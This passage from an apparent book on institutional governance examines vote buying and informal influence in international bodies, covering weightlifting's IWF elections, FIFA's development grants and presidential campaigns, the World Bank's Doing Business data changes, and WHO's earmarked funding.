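Foreign aid goes to governments, and Microsoft's partners joined their national committees openly. Paying delegates cash for their votes is simpler but rarely leaves a record. Sports federations are an exception because investigators have examined their bank statements and servers and interviewed people who saw the money change hands. The record is most detailed for weightlifting.

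### How a president stayed in office

The International Weightlifting Federation (IWF) had 192 member federations with one vote each. Every four years their delegates elected the president and most of the executive board by secret ballot. Tamás Aján of Hungary had been the IWF's general secretary from 1975 and its president from 2000. In January 2020 the German broadcaster ARD aired a documentary alleging corruption and doping cover-ups, and the federation hired Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who had investigated state-sponsored doping in Russia. His team published its findings that June in the *Independent Investigator Report to the Oversight and Integrity Commission* (McLaren Independent Weightlifting Investigation, 2020).

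The scheme began with Aján partly choosing who could vote by overlooking some federations' arrears. To vote, a federation had to pay its dues, just $500 a year, by the end of March in an election year. In 2009, 129 federations received voting rights, though only 90 had paid any dues that year, many of them only for earlier years. Aján accepted late payments in cash or didn't ask for the money at all. Most of the late payers were African or Asian.

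Aján then withdrew $182,000 in cash from a federation account on April 22, 2013, and another $223,000 on May 15, days before the electoral congress in Moscow. He had $218,000 available for the 2017 congress in Bangkok. The ledgers list no purpose for the withdrawals, although the investigators accept that some of the money paid for attendance fees and other congress costs.

Aján left the bribery to brokers, often board members or continental officials with allies among the delegates. The brokers paid between $5,000 and $30,000 a vote. According to the investigators, one broker went to the wrong hotel room and offered an envelope containing $30,000 to the president of Bahrain's Olympic committee, mistaking him for an African delegate.

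Bribed delegates had to vote for preferred candidates to fill eight posts, including the presidency. Investigators found a list of these candidates on the hard drives of Aján's son-in-law, who was the federation's director general. Someone had photographed the list a month before the 2017 election. The delegates then received printed slips with an X beside each name to copy in the voting booth. The names on the slips matched the published result for all eight posts.

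In 2017 the brokers also kept the bribed delegates away from everyone else, which prevented Aján's opponents from making a last counteroffer. The group flew to Thailand through Doha, stayed in a separate hotel, received a daily allowance and a boat cruise, and took a bus to the congress on the morning of the vote.

Because the ballot was secret, the brokers at first relied on an honor system. Later, they required delegates to show a photograph of their marked ballot, but some cheated by using erasable ink or by asking for a second ballot after taking the picture. The 2017 election used an ink stamp instead of a pen, which at least stopped delegates from using erasable ink. Two witnesses saw camera flashes inside the voting booths, and one gave the investigators a picture of a delegate photographing a ballot.

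Delegates received payment after a broker had checked the photograph. In earlier years brokers took the money to delegates' hotel rooms. In 2017 witnesses saw delegates queuing in a hotel corridor, where a man was handing each of them $5,000 from a bag. They identified him as Intarat Yodbangtoey of Thailand, the federation's first vice-president. When he told the president of one member federation that the money had run out, the president reportedly replied, "I want my money now; I've voted for you."

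At $5,000 a vote, the known withdrawals of $218,000 would have paid for 43 votes. That is fewer than the 65 needed for a majority, if about as many federations voted in 2017 as had voting rights in 2009. But the investigators heard that the bribes went to swing voters, including federations that had opposed Aján. Each federation that switched from his opponent to him would have moved the margin by two votes, so 43 switches would have moved it by 86.

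Two candidates, one for president in 2013 and the other for a board seat in 2017, each said that delegates who had promised to support him visited him the night before the vote and asked him to withdraw. Both refused and lost. Ma Wenguang, a former general secretary, said that Aján's opponents had to spend their own money while Aján could use the federation's.

### The missing money and the hidden doping tests

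The investigators could not account for $10.4 million in cash from 2009 to 2019. Aján had collected about $6.2 million in fees and fines and withdrawn about $21.7 million from federation accounts, some of which the board and the auditors didn't know existed. The investigators found records of about $17.5 million being spent or put back in the bank. Nobody knows how much of the missing money was used to buy votes. The investigators warned that the total could change because the federation had not given them all its records.

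About $3 million of the cash came from doping fines that countries paid into the fund Aján controlled. He could also use doping tests to threaten members, and one witness recalled him saying he could turn a member's samples "dirty". The investigators found 40 positive tests hidden in the federation's records, some from gold and silver medalists. The federation had also waited months to tell 18 Azerbaijani lifters they had failed tests, and some won medals in the meantime. In a letter recovered from the servers, Azerbaijan's sports minister thanked Aján for delaying suspensions until after games in Baku.

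Board members who owed their seats to Aján had little reason to ask about any of this. Weightlifting fits the definition of capture most closely of the cases so far, because one man ran the organization for his own benefit for years and the members kept re-electing him.

### Aján's denial

Aján resigned in April 2020, before the findings came out. He replied to them in an open letter, which Newstap's *Weightlifting* reprinted, that "the claims against me are unfounded." He argued that the board had approved every budget and that independent Swiss auditors had approved the accounts. This defense is weak because the auditors worked from books that left out whole bank accounts.

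In an April interview with Szoczi (2020), in *IWF*, Aján said that he took cash from countries without normal bank transfers, and that everyone got a receipt. But the investigators found that the federations of Iran and Venezuela, like all but two of the members, had paid by bank transfer at some point, and that 133 receipts appeared to be missing.

He had a stronger case in complaining that McLaren never showed him the allegations in time to answer them. The evidence about elections relies heavily on unnamed witnesses, and McLaren gave a fuller version only to the federation's oversight commission, in confidence. Of the 20 national officials the team contacted, four responded, and only one was of much help.

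Intarat also denied bribing anyone, arguing that there were no rival candidates to beat and that Swiss election officials had supervised the congress, according to Nation Thailand's *Thai weightlifting chief denies offering bribes at world congress* (2020). But Aján did have a rival, Antonio Urso, who also ran in 2013, and officials watching a ballot box would not have seen payments in a hotel corridor.

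The list, the slips, the bank records and the photograph all fit the witnesses' accounts, so the investigation is strong evidence of how the scheme worked and weaker evidence of how much each person received. NBC Sports reported that the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned Aján for life in 2022 for complicity in doping violations, not for buying votes.

The practice may also have continued without him. Phil Andrews, the head of USA Weightlifting, said he had told the investigators about suspected vote rigging in the Pan American federation's February 2020 elections (Boffa, 2020, *McLaren Report on International Weightlifting Federation*). Those elections took place after the inquiry had begun.

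### Envelopes in Port of Spain

In May 2011, three weeks before FIFA's presidential election, Caribbean football officials met in a hotel in Port of Spain, Trinidad. Mohamed bin Hammam of Qatar, who was running against the incumbent, Sepp Blatter, asked for their support. Officials could then collect a "gift" from a hotel room, an envelope containing $40,000 in cash. Jack Warner, the Trinidadian who led football in the region, told them the next day that the money came from bin Hammam.

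The Caribbean had 25 of FIFA's 208 votes, so paying $40,000 for each would have cost $1 million. Unlike weightlifting's brokers, the givers paid before the vote and had no known way to check how delegates voted, so they relied on gratitude. Fred Lunn of the Bahamas photographed the cash and returned it, and his federation reported the offer. Bin Hammam denied bribery but withdrew from the election, and Blatter won unopposed.

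FIFA banned bin Hammam for life. The Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban in 2012 for lack of evidence but stressed that it was not finding him innocent. FIFA then banned him again over his conduct as head of Asian football.

### The vote on the 2018 and 2022 World Cups

FIFA's executive committee, which had 24 members, used to choose the hosts of the men's World Cup. On one day in December 2010, it chose Russia for 2018 and Qatar for 2022. Only 22 members voted, because FIFA had suspended two after *Sunday Times* reporters posed as lobbyists and filmed them discussing money. One of them, Amos Adamu of Nigeria, had asked for $800,000 to build football pitches and wanted it paid to him directly.

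Twelve votes were enough to win. American prosecutors alleged in 2020 that Warner was promised $5 million and a Guatemalan member $1 million to vote for Russia, and that South American members took bribes to vote for Qatar. Russia and Qatar denied buying votes, and Warner has denied wrongdoing.

### Why delegates could sell

In all these cases, the money was for the person who voted. A government that sells its vote for aid has to weigh the harm to its relations with other countries, and the aid may have to satisfy several ministries. A weightlifting delegate might accept $5,000 because the delegate keeps the money and the federation at home suffers any harm from the decision.

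Secret ballots are meant to protect voters from pressure, and there is a good case for them. But here they kept federations from seeing how their own delegates had voted, while a broker could check with a photograph of the ballot. Government delegates who vote by secret ballot have the same opportunity to sell their votes, although a foreign ministry can punish an ambassador it suspects.

The rules also did little to deter delegates. The weightlifting federation's code of ethics did not make buying votes an offense, though it covered some of what the brokers did. McLaren recommended that the federation consider weighted voting, which would at least have given national federations with few lifters less voting power to sell than large ones.

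Similar allegations continue in other sports. In November 2026, Madata.GR's *Αναταραχή στην παγκόσμια σκοποβολή* reported that a disciplinary body of the world shooting federation had banned the head of the European confederation for three years in a case involving promises of funding and alleged influence on voters. In September, Ukraine's chess federation released a recording in which a Russian official allegedly describes bribing delegates before the 2018 world chess federation election, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine publishes audio alleging Russian bribery and vote-rigging before FIDE election*.

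### Is a larger electorate harder to bribe?

In 2013 FIFA gave the choice of World Cup host to its whole membership, now 211 national associations. A buyer who needed 12 votes in 2010 would now need 106, but they might not cost much more in total. In the rival-buyer model with indifferent voters, going from 21 voters to 211 raises the total cost by only about 4 percent, because each voter gets less. At the Caribbean price of $40,000 each, 106 votes would cost about $4.2 million, less than prosecutors say Warner alone was promised. This comparison is rough, because the Caribbean price was for votes on the FIFA presidency, not on a World Cup host.

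A larger electorate makes bribery harder to hide. If each delegate has a 2 percent chance of reporting an offer, a buyer who approaches 12 delegates has a 78 percent chance of keeping the bribery secret, while one who approaches 106 has a 12 percent chance. A single official's report exposed the envelopes in Port of Spain. But exposure only helps if someone acts on it. Many witnesses said it was common knowledge among weightlifting delegates which group Aján had bought, and nothing happened until a television documentary forced an inquiry.

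FIFA's members first used their new power to choose the World Cup host in 2018, when they picked the United States, Canada and Mexico over Morocco for the 2026 tournament by 134 votes to 65. FIFA published every association's vote, which let people in each association check on their delegates but also let governments see whom to reward or punish. In 2024 the members approved the hosts of the 2030 and 2034 tournaments by acclamation, because each had only one bid. Influence over who could bid then mattered more than influence over voters. FIFA's leaders can also win support legally, through development grants.

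A government-led committee in South Korea has proposed a far larger electorate, letting about 20,000 people choose the president of the national football association by online vote. *FIFA and AFC examine South Korean election reforms* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that FIFA and the Asian confederation objected that this could undermine ballot secrecy and recommended an election centered on the association's general assembly. Buying thousands of votes would be difficult to organize, but someone voting on a phone at home can show a broker the screen without sneaking a camera into a booth.

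Even in a large electorate, a few votes can decide a close election. In June 2026 the president of the world ski federation lost his post by 65 votes to 64, according to the Associated Press' *World ski president Eliasch loses election by one vote and alleges IOC influence* (2026). One delegate changing sides would have kept him in office. He blamed interference by the International Olympic Committee and did not allege bribery.

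## Development money and elections at FIFA

The envelopes in Port of Spain caused a scandal because officials were offered cash in private. A sitting FIFA president can win the same votes legally. FIFA earns billions of dollars from the World Cup and shares part of the money with the national associations that elect its president. Associations that like their share can keep re-electing the president who provides it. This is patronage, but the money goes to the association rather than to its delegate, pays for pitches and coaches, and comes out of a budget that the members approve.

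### How the money reaches the voters

Most of FIFA's income comes from selling broadcasting, marketing and licensing rights. By one estimate it earned about $15 billion in the cycle that ended with the 2026 World Cup. Since 2016 it has shared some of its income through the FIFA Forward program, which offers each of the 211 associations roughly the same sum. The table combines figures from FIFA's July briefing for members (2026) and Gallagher's *FIFA Council meets as Infantino faces funding and governance scrutiny* (2026).

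| Period | Available to each association |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 (four years) | $1 million |
| 2016–2018 | $5 million |
| 2019–2022 | $6 million |
| 2023–2026 | $8 million |
| 2027–2030, original plan | $10 million |
| 2027–2030, July 2026 proposal | $20 million, plus up to $20 million more |
| 2027–2030, October 2026 proposal | $25 million |

Each member association has one vote, and equal grants matter most to the smallest members. A grant of $8 million comes to about $80 per inhabitant in Tonga, which has about 100,000 people, and about half a cent per inhabitant in India. England's association earns hundreds of millions of pounds a year and would hardly notice the grant, while a very small association might depend on it.

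Gianni Infantino promised associations bigger payments before his first election in 2016 (Richau, Emrich and Follert, *Quid Pro Quo!*, 2019). The grant then rose fivefold, and nobody stood against him in 2019 or 2023. An elected president has a large say over the next budget, which helps in the following election. A challenger can promise money too, but can't pay any before the vote.

A president can also offer places at the World Cup. The 2026 tournament had 48 teams, up from 32, and ten of them were African. An association that had little chance of qualifying under the old format gains from the expansion even if its team never wins a match.

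### FIFA as a political machine

Political machines were party organizations that ran many American cities by trading jobs and favors for votes. Richau and colleagues argue that FIFA works in much the same way. They use political scientist James Scott's definition of a machine as an organization that cares less about principles than about keeping its leaders in office and distributing income to the people who run it and work for it. Machines do best where voters are poor.

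The study divides FIFA's payments into rule-based and discretionary ones. Rule-based payments include prize money and the compensation that clubs receive for releasing players to tournaments. FIFA sets their terms in advance, so a president can't easily use them to reward an ally. Discretionary payments include project grants that associations apply for. Richau and colleagues argue that FIFA's leaders use discretionary money to please selected associations in return for their support. Poor associations are the most attractive targets, and members of the African and Asian confederations, many of them small and poor, have 100 of the 211 votes.

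Richau and colleagues trace the use of development money in FIFA elections to João Havelange of Brazil, who became president in 1974, when FIFA had 143 members. Most of those that have joined since are from developing countries. Havelange campaigned around the world, and sponsors such as Adidas and Coca-Cola supplied the money to keep his promises. He was president for 24 years, and his successor, Sepp Blatter, for 17. Before the 2011 election, Blatter promised $1 billion for development if he won. But they think steady support throughout a presidency mattered more than spending just before a vote.

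The best evidence that development money bought votes at FIFA is how loyal the member associations remained to Blatter despite years of corruption allegations. In May 2015 they re-elected him two days after Swiss police arrested several senior football officials in Zurich at the request of the United States. It is hard to believe they were voting on the quality of his management. But loyalty can have other causes, such as resentment of Europe's dominance of football, which African associations had complained about for decades.

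The study relies on anecdotes and cites the small number of cases as the reason. It doesn't show how much discretionary money each association received or how each voted. The presidential ballot is secret, so researchers can't simply match grants to votes the way Dippel matched aid to whaling votes.

FIFA Forward combines rules and discretion. A rule sets how much each association can receive, but FIFA's administration has to approve projects before paying for them. It could therefore favor a loyal association by approving its projects faster or checking its accounts less carefully, and this favoritism would not show up in a table of equal grants.

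According to the study, a machine could fall if its leaders fail to keep more than half of the members satisfied, or if the same minority is dissatisfied every year and becomes a permanent opposition. Sponsors may also lose confidence if leaders use too much discretion, and income may then shrink. In 2026 Infantino faced a settled opposition, mostly in Europe.

### An offer of $40 million each

On July 28, 2026, nine days after the World Cup final, FIFA announced a plan to move its commercial and event business into a new company, FIFA Forward Enterprise, valued at $20 billion. FIFA would keep control and sell a minority stake to investors. The expected lead investor was Thrive Eternal, a company started by Joshua Kushner, whose brother is President Donald Trump's son-in-law.

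Each association would receive $20 million in regular grants for 2027 to 2030 and could claim up to $20 million more as a single payment. FIFA hoped to raise up to $4.2 billion from the sale, or about $20 million for each of its 211 member associations. It was therefore proposing to give all the proceeds to its members, a majority of whom had to approve the sale.

According to SuperSport's *FIFA issues deadline to members over plan to sell 4 billion stake*, Infantino offered associations a $10 billion package in a letter if they accepted the plan. If they rejected it, the smaller increase already budgeted, $2.7 billion in total, would go ahead. Opponents called the offer "pure bribery", according to News Central's *FIFA Seeks Support With $40 Million Incentive*.

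Whether the offer was vote buying depends on what an association would have lost by voting no. Some press reports said that associations would receive the money if they backed the plan. FIFA clarified on July 31 that each would receive the $20 million in regular grants "irrespective of its individual support", as long as the majority approved. The other $20 million would be open to every association that wanted it. On those terms, an association could vote no and still collect everything if the plan passed, so FIFA was not paying for individual votes, and the offer was more like a party's promise to cut everyone's taxes if it wins.

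But the offer tied a popular payment to a controversial sale, so an association that wanted the money but disliked the sale had to take both or neither. FIFA could have paid for much of the increase without selling anything, since its October plan would take more than $3.5 billion from its reserves. Infantino maintained that the sale would have paid for more support than FIFA could responsibly provide itself. That is partly right, because the July package was worth up to $15 million more to each association than the October one.

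The plan drew objections within a day. *FIFA Draws Fury Over Plan to Sell Stakes in World Cup* (Jeyaretnam, *Time*, 2026) reported criticism from three continental confederations, which together represent 136 of the 211 associations. UEFA, the European confederation, criticized the sale itself and was reportedly considering a World Cup boycott. The Asian confederation and CONCACAF, which covers North America, Central America and the Caribbean, mainly objected that FIFA had announced the plan before discussing it with them.

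Late on July 31 Infantino withdrew the plan. In a statement published by FIFA, he said the plan had caused divisions that made it no longer worthwhile "regardless of the level of support". FIFA later acknowledged mistakes, apologized to its members and promised a review.

The plan collapsed in three days even though it promised associations up to five times their current grants, which a simple account of patronage would not have predicted. The associations never voted on it, so nobody knows whether the small ones would have turned the money down. Confederation leaders made most of the public objections. European teams also attract much of the World Cup's audience, so a boycott would have threatened FIFA's income however the vote went. The episode is better evidence that rich members have power outside the ballot than that poor members can resist a large grant.

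### The campaign for March 2027

In August the six Nordic associations withdrew their confidence in Infantino and called for an independent review of how FIFA is run. The French federation withdrew its support in September.

At a conference in Cape Verde in October, by contrast, all 54 African associations pledged to support Infantino's re-election. *African associations back Infantino as he promises more funding* (Brown, 2026) reports that Infantino promised to increase resources for the continent without giving a figure. He reminded his audience that FIFA Forward had invested $1 billion in Africa over ten years. Patrice Motsepe, who heads the African confederation, called the support unconditional and attributed it to "the history and the support that Gianni has given to African football".

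The promise probably didn't change many votes, although it looks like an exchange of money for them. The same associations had unanimously endorsed him in 2023, according to China Money Network's *Fifa's $20 Billion World Cup Plan* (2026). If money explains their loyalty, the payments of the previous ten years are the more likely reason, which would fit Richau and colleagues' view that steady support matters more than election promises.

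A week later, Infantino proposed a $6.35 billion development fund that would give each association $25 million over four years and each of the six confederations $99 million. Euronews' *FIFA proposes €5.5bn football development fund amid Infantino scrutiny* (2026) noted that European leaders were looking for a candidate to unseat him at the time. The plan was due before FIFA's Council, its governing board, on October 15. It also needs final approval from the full membership in Rabat on March 18, 2027, according to Rivero (2026), in *Infantino pretende aprobar una entrega millonaria de la FIFA en Marruecos*. The same meeting will elect the president, so the associations may vote on the same day on the largest grants in FIFA's history and on whether to re-elect the man who proposed them.

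Infantino's critics, the presidents of UEFA and CONCACAF, had asked FIFA to pay each association a one-time $10 million from its reserves, as Brown reported in *UEFA and Concacaf press FIFA over US$2bn funding proposal* (2026). If that came on top of the $10 million originally planned, each association would get $20 million, compared with $25 million under Infantino's October plan. Both sides were therefore competing for the associations' votes with FIFA's money. The October plan would raise each association's grant by $15 million, which is 375 times the $40,000 in each Port of Spain envelope.

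Three people had submitted candidacies for FIFA president when nominations closed on November 18: Infantino; Philippe Diallo, president of the French federation; and Kohzo Tashima, honorary president of Japan's (Gallagher, 2026, *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers*). Diallo has the backing of European leaders, and both challengers have made better governance a main theme. FIFA's electoral committee has until February 18 to tell members which candidates it has admitted. If it admits either challenger, this will be Infantino's first contested election since 2016.

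Infantino is ahead in endorsements. The Asian confederation, with 46 members, reaffirmed its support in October, and South America's ten associations did the same in November (Gallagher, *CONMEBOL unanimously backs Infantino re-election bid*, 2026). If every association in Africa, Asia and South America except Japan voted for him, he would have 109 votes. He needs 106 to beat a single opponent, so if four of these associations defected, he would need votes from elsewhere.

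Some defections are likely. Tashima's candidacy already shows that an Asian association can ignore its confederation's choice. The African endorsement may also be weaker than it looks. At an African assembly in Abuja on November 21, Motsepe asked the representatives of all 54 associations to stand and applaud Infantino while Diallo was in the room, according to allAfrica's *Élection FIFA* (2026). Anyone who stayed seated would have been easy to notice, but the vote in Rabat will be secret, and some of those who stood may choose someone else.

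### The case for sharing the money

There is a good defense of this system. The World Cup belongs to the whole membership, but without redistribution, football's money would mostly stay in the few rich countries where clubs and television companies earn it. Infantino argues that FIFA has a responsibility to narrow the gap between wealthy and poorer associations (Brown, *FIFA revolt shifts towards 2027 succession battle*, 2026). Associations with little income would probably vote for redistribution under almost any fair system. Similarly, people don't usually call a government corrupt because pensioners support the party that raised their pensions.

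The money also pays for real projects. By FIFA's count, its Forward program is funding about 1,600 of them in the 2023 to 2026 cycle, and about 570 new pitches. The number of pitches doesn't show how many people use them, but even a badly run program of this size would probably leave some countries with facilities they could not otherwise have afforded.

FIFA also credits the grants with helping Cape Verde and Curaçao reach their first World Cup in 2026. That claim is harder to judge because the tournament had 16 more places than the previous one, and some new countries would have qualified without the grants.

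Another point in the program's favor is that its opponents would get the same money, whereas the boss of a political machine would normally reserve the benefits for supporters. The Nordic associations and France want Infantino out, but each would receive $25 million under the October plan.

The critics don't object to redistribution. UEFA and CONCACAF wanted FIFA to pay members more in 2026, and their dispute with Infantino was mostly about where the money should come from and who should decide. This weakens the suggestion that the grants exist only to keep Infantino in office, since his rivals would make them too.

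The defense assumes that the people who vote represent football in their countries. Delegates are officials of their associations, and players and supporters have no direct say. Richau and colleagues mention allegations that some development money went straight to national officials. If officials benefit personally and the pitches are not built, the associations' support for the program is weak evidence of what their countries' footballers want.

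### Telling patronage from fair redistribution

Grants rose, and the associations that needed them most supported the president who raised them. This would happen whether he wanted only to stay in office or only to develop football, and he may well want both.

Equal grants could be meant for development or for buying votes. Grants based on need would give Chad more than Switzerland and India more than Tonga, while equal grants match the money to the votes. But an equal share is a simple rule that a president can't easily bend, and even a tiny association has to pay for an office, a national team and travel. Equal payments would also make sense for someone buying votes, since in the rival-buyer model a buyer does better by paying the whole membership when voters are nearly indifferent.

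The timing in 2026 suggests vote buying, but there are other possible explanations. Before the dispute, FIFA planned to give each association $10 million in the next cycle, and after an opposition had formed, the proposal rose to $25 million. However, the World Cup had earned more than FIFA expected, and the opposition itself was asking for larger payments. Competition for votes may also have made FIFA's leaders more responsive to their members, as elections are supposed to do.

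A better test would look at how FIFA treats associations that defy its president. The Nordic and French associations broke with Infantino publicly, on known dates. Researchers could compare how long FIFA took to approve their projects, how often it held back payments and how strictly it audited them before and after those dates. Like the Security Council research, this test would compare each member with its own past. If FIFA uses the money as patronage, dissenters should wait longer after the break and loyal associations should get easier treatment. If it applies its rules fairly, neither group's treatment should change.

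Researchers could also use the published votes on the host of the 2026 World Cup. If FIFA afterwards approved projects faster for associations that voted for the winning North American bid than for those that voted for Morocco, that would suggest a reward. The evidence would be weak, though, unless Infantino clearly wanted that bid to win and FIFA had treated the two groups alike before the vote.

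Comparing spending before elections would be less useful, because FIFA has had only a few presidential elections since Forward began, and two of them had a single candidate. World Cup income also arrives on the same four-year cycle as the elections, so researchers would struggle to tell whether a rise in payments just before a contested election came from patronage or from that income.

The most useful data would show whether support depends on who controls the money. If the members fixed the grants before nominations opened, or all the candidates committed to the same amount, an association would lose no grant money by changing presidents. Continued support for Infantino would then be better evidence of approval or gratitude than of worry about the next payment. The 2027 election could come fairly close to this test if Diallo and Tashima clearly promise to match the $25 million and the associations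 believe them. But a secret ballot would show only the totals, and a large victory for Infantino could still reflect the previous ten years of grants.

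## Influence through staff, budgets and technical drafting

FIFA's president needs the members' votes, so his influence eventually shows up in an election. A state or company can also influence an organization between elections, through its officials, its funding or the experts who draft its texts. The members vote on a budget or draft that others have already shaped, and sometimes they don't vote at all.

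### Why powerful states accept equal votes

Randall Stone's *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013) offers a theory of why powerful states join organizations where other members can outvote them. It distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of the rights that the rules grant, such as votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get a result outside normal channels, for example by lobbying the organization's head. Structural power comes from having a good alternative to the organization, especially one whose use would hurt the other members.

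A state that can easily manage without an organization can't credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage it. Stone argues that members therefore settle on an unspoken exchange, in which weak states get a larger share of formal power than their strength would earn them and powerful states get their way informally when they care intensely. Formal power then decides ordinary business.

This can suit both sides, as an invented example shows. Suppose a powerful state gains 2 from membership in an ordinary year, but every tenth year a rule would make it lose 50. It would lose an average of 3.2 a year, so it would leave. If it can get around the rule in the tenth year and lose only 5 through bad publicity, it gains an average of 1.3 a year and stays. A weak member that gains 1 in ordinary years and loses 4 when the powerful state gets its way still gains an average of 0.5 a year. But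 if the powerful state did this every fourth year, the weak member would be better off leaving. Stone thinks organizations survive when meddling harms the powerful state enough to keep it rare, but not so much that the state quits.

How hard it is to influence a decision depends partly on who makes it. Judges have to give legal reasons, which makes private pressure hard to hide. An official with wide discretion is much easier to influence. Assemblies fall in between, because states debate in the open but someone sets the agenda beforehand.

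Stone's main evidence comes from the IMF. In *Controlling Institutions*, he predicts that American influence will appear as exceptions to the Fund's rules, and only when an important country urgently needs a loan. He tests this on the Fund's records of loan conditions and on five financial crises, and concludes that a weak board and a strong management let Washington control the Fund through a back channel. He also thinks the United States used this channel too often, and that the IMF lost much of its legitimacy in poorer countries as a result.

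Other scholars give power less weight. According to Stone's 2013 article, Kleine argues that EU governments depart from their voting rules mainly to help a government in political trouble at home. The article also reports Morrison's finding that the World Bank had become less generous to developing countries on its own board. The United States and other donors had used informal influence to secure the reforms that caused this change, so informal influence can also reduce favoritism.

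If Stone is right, equal votes and informal influence go together. Equal votes give small states the most formal power relative to their strength, so powerful states have the most reason to seek influence informally. A buyer who wins a majority may therefore find that the organization still doesn't act against a powerful member.

### Who holds the senior posts

No rule requires it, but by custom an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the IMF, and UNICEF has always had an American director. In 2020 Chinese officials headed four of the UN's fifteen specialized agencies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which writes technical standards.

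The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from governments, but an official may serve their government's interests without being told to. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who had run the UN's economic and social department, said on Chinese television in 2018 that he had ordered a Uyghur activist out of a UN meeting, and that an official had to defend China's interests in such matters. Such admissions are rare, and nationality alone is weak evidence of bias. Houlin Zhao, the Chinese head of the ITU until the end of 2022, publicly questioned American warnings about the telecommunications company Huawei, but an official from another country might have done the same.

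A powerful state can also try to remove an official it dislikes. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accused its Brazilian head, José Bustani, of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its funding. The members, who have one vote each, dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have weakened the case for war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. His removal may influence later officials even when no vote is held.

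### The Doing Business inquiry

The best-documented case of pressure on staff comes from the World Bank, where votes depend mainly on each member's shareholding. The bank's annual report, *Doing Business*, ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2020 the bank found irregular changes in the data, and its board hired a law firm to find out who was responsible. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

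In 2017 the bank was asking its members for more capital, and China was worried about how the bank would recalculate ownership shares. Chinese officials complained repeatedly to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that China's ranking of 78th did not reflect its reforms. On October 11 staff sent Kim's office the final rankings for the next report, which put China 85th. China's score had improved, but countries ranked close to it had improved more.

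A manager approved the report for printing on October 16. The next day Kim's aides told the team to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised China's rank to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive, then took charge and rejected this for political reasons. A manager suggested counting only the better of China's two cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of averaging them. That would have raised the scores of similar countries too, so it didn't help China's rank.

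Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva and one of the report's founders, then worked with the managers to find data they could change with some justification and little effect on other countries. In one case, experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans, so the team gave China more credit for it. Together with changes to the data on starting a business and paying taxes, this raised China's score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th. The head of the research department said Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

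The rest of the report was unchanged, and an outside reader would have had trouble noticing three defensible adjustments. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already warned how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*. By then she headed the IMF, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in office. Djankov denied any part in the 2018 edition, but emails and building access records contradicted him. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes. They did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, since governments often complained about their rankings.

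The staff who made the changes knew the changes were wrong. They believed the orders came from the top of the bank, and some needed their short-term contracts to stay in the United States. They also had few written rules to cite if they refused.

Saudi Arabia was paying the bank for advice, including on how to improve its *Doing Business* results. Jordan was due to top the 2020 edition's list of most improved countries until staff altered Saudi Arabia's data to put that country first. Machen and colleagues thought one likely motive was to reward an important client. But Djankov also had the team lower Azerbaijan's score because he doubted its reforms were real, so not every alteration reflected a government's influence.

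China held less than 5 percent of the votes in the bank's main lending arm, and no member voted on the bank's ranking. China still had influence over the ranking because the bank's managers wanted its support for the capital increase. Weighted voting therefore does not prevent this kind of influence. An organization that rated the safety of countries' AI systems would get similar complaints under any voting rule, and would be most vulnerable to them when it was also asking those countries for money.

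The investigators recommended keeping the rankings inside the team until they were final, having outsiders audit the data, and publishing it so researchers could check the results, but the bank ended the report instead.

### Earmarked money at the World Health Organization

Each WHO member has one vote on the organization's budget, but dues cover only a small part of it. Most of the rest comes from voluntary contributions, and donors earmark most of those. According to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), the organization could spend as it chose only 42 percent of the funding for its base budget, which covers regular programs and excludes emergency appeals and polio. That share came from dues (19 percent), voluntary contributions without conditions (9 percent) and charges for administering donors' projects (14 percent). Donors had attached conditions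 to the other 58 percent.

The table shows the budget that the members approved for 2024 and 2025 and how much of it the WHO had raised or expected by March 2025.

| Priority | Approved budget | Share funded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to health care | $1,966 million | 108% |
| Protection from health emergencies | $1,214 million | 62% |
| Healthier living | $438 million | 77% |
| Running the WHO and supporting countries | $1,350 million | 86% |

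The differences are larger within these groups. Essential health services had 111 percent of their approved funding, while work to protect people from ruinous medical bills had 44 percent. The WHO can't move earmarked money from one to the other and did not have enough flexible money to fill the gaps, so the funding reflected donors' priorities instead of those the members had voted for.

The WHO's dependence on donors has grown since the United States announced its withdrawal in January 2025. In 2022, members agreed to raise dues from 16 percent of the base budget in 2020–2021 to half by 2030–2031, according to the WHO. But dues have fallen to 17 percent, and donors now earmark 91 percent of voluntary contributions for specific uses, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, written before the May 2026 assembly. Members have also cut the base budget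 for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. China now pays the largest dues but gave little voluntarily in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

Research is less conclusive on whether donors change the WHO's decisions as well as its spending. *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* recounts that by 1994 many donors were funding separate programs and sitting on the committees that managed them. Critics were already complaining that the WHO's priorities reflected donors' preferences. The same work reports that large contributors have opposed evidence-based guidelines on sugar, tobacco control and breast-milk substitutes. In those cases a government was defending an industry, and did not necessarily use earmarked funding to do so.

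*Evidence uptake is only part of the process*, which draws on interviews about malaria treatment guidelines, found that one philanthropic organization paid for key staff posts and more than half of the operating budget of the WHO's malaria program. The program regularly reported to this donor on how it used its resources. Most interviewees who discussed the subject, including some from donor organizations, said that donors did not directly influence policy decisions, though one described indirect influence. Interviewees might not notice such influence or might not want to admit it, so their denials are only moderate evidence. It is also hard to know what the program would have studied with other funding.

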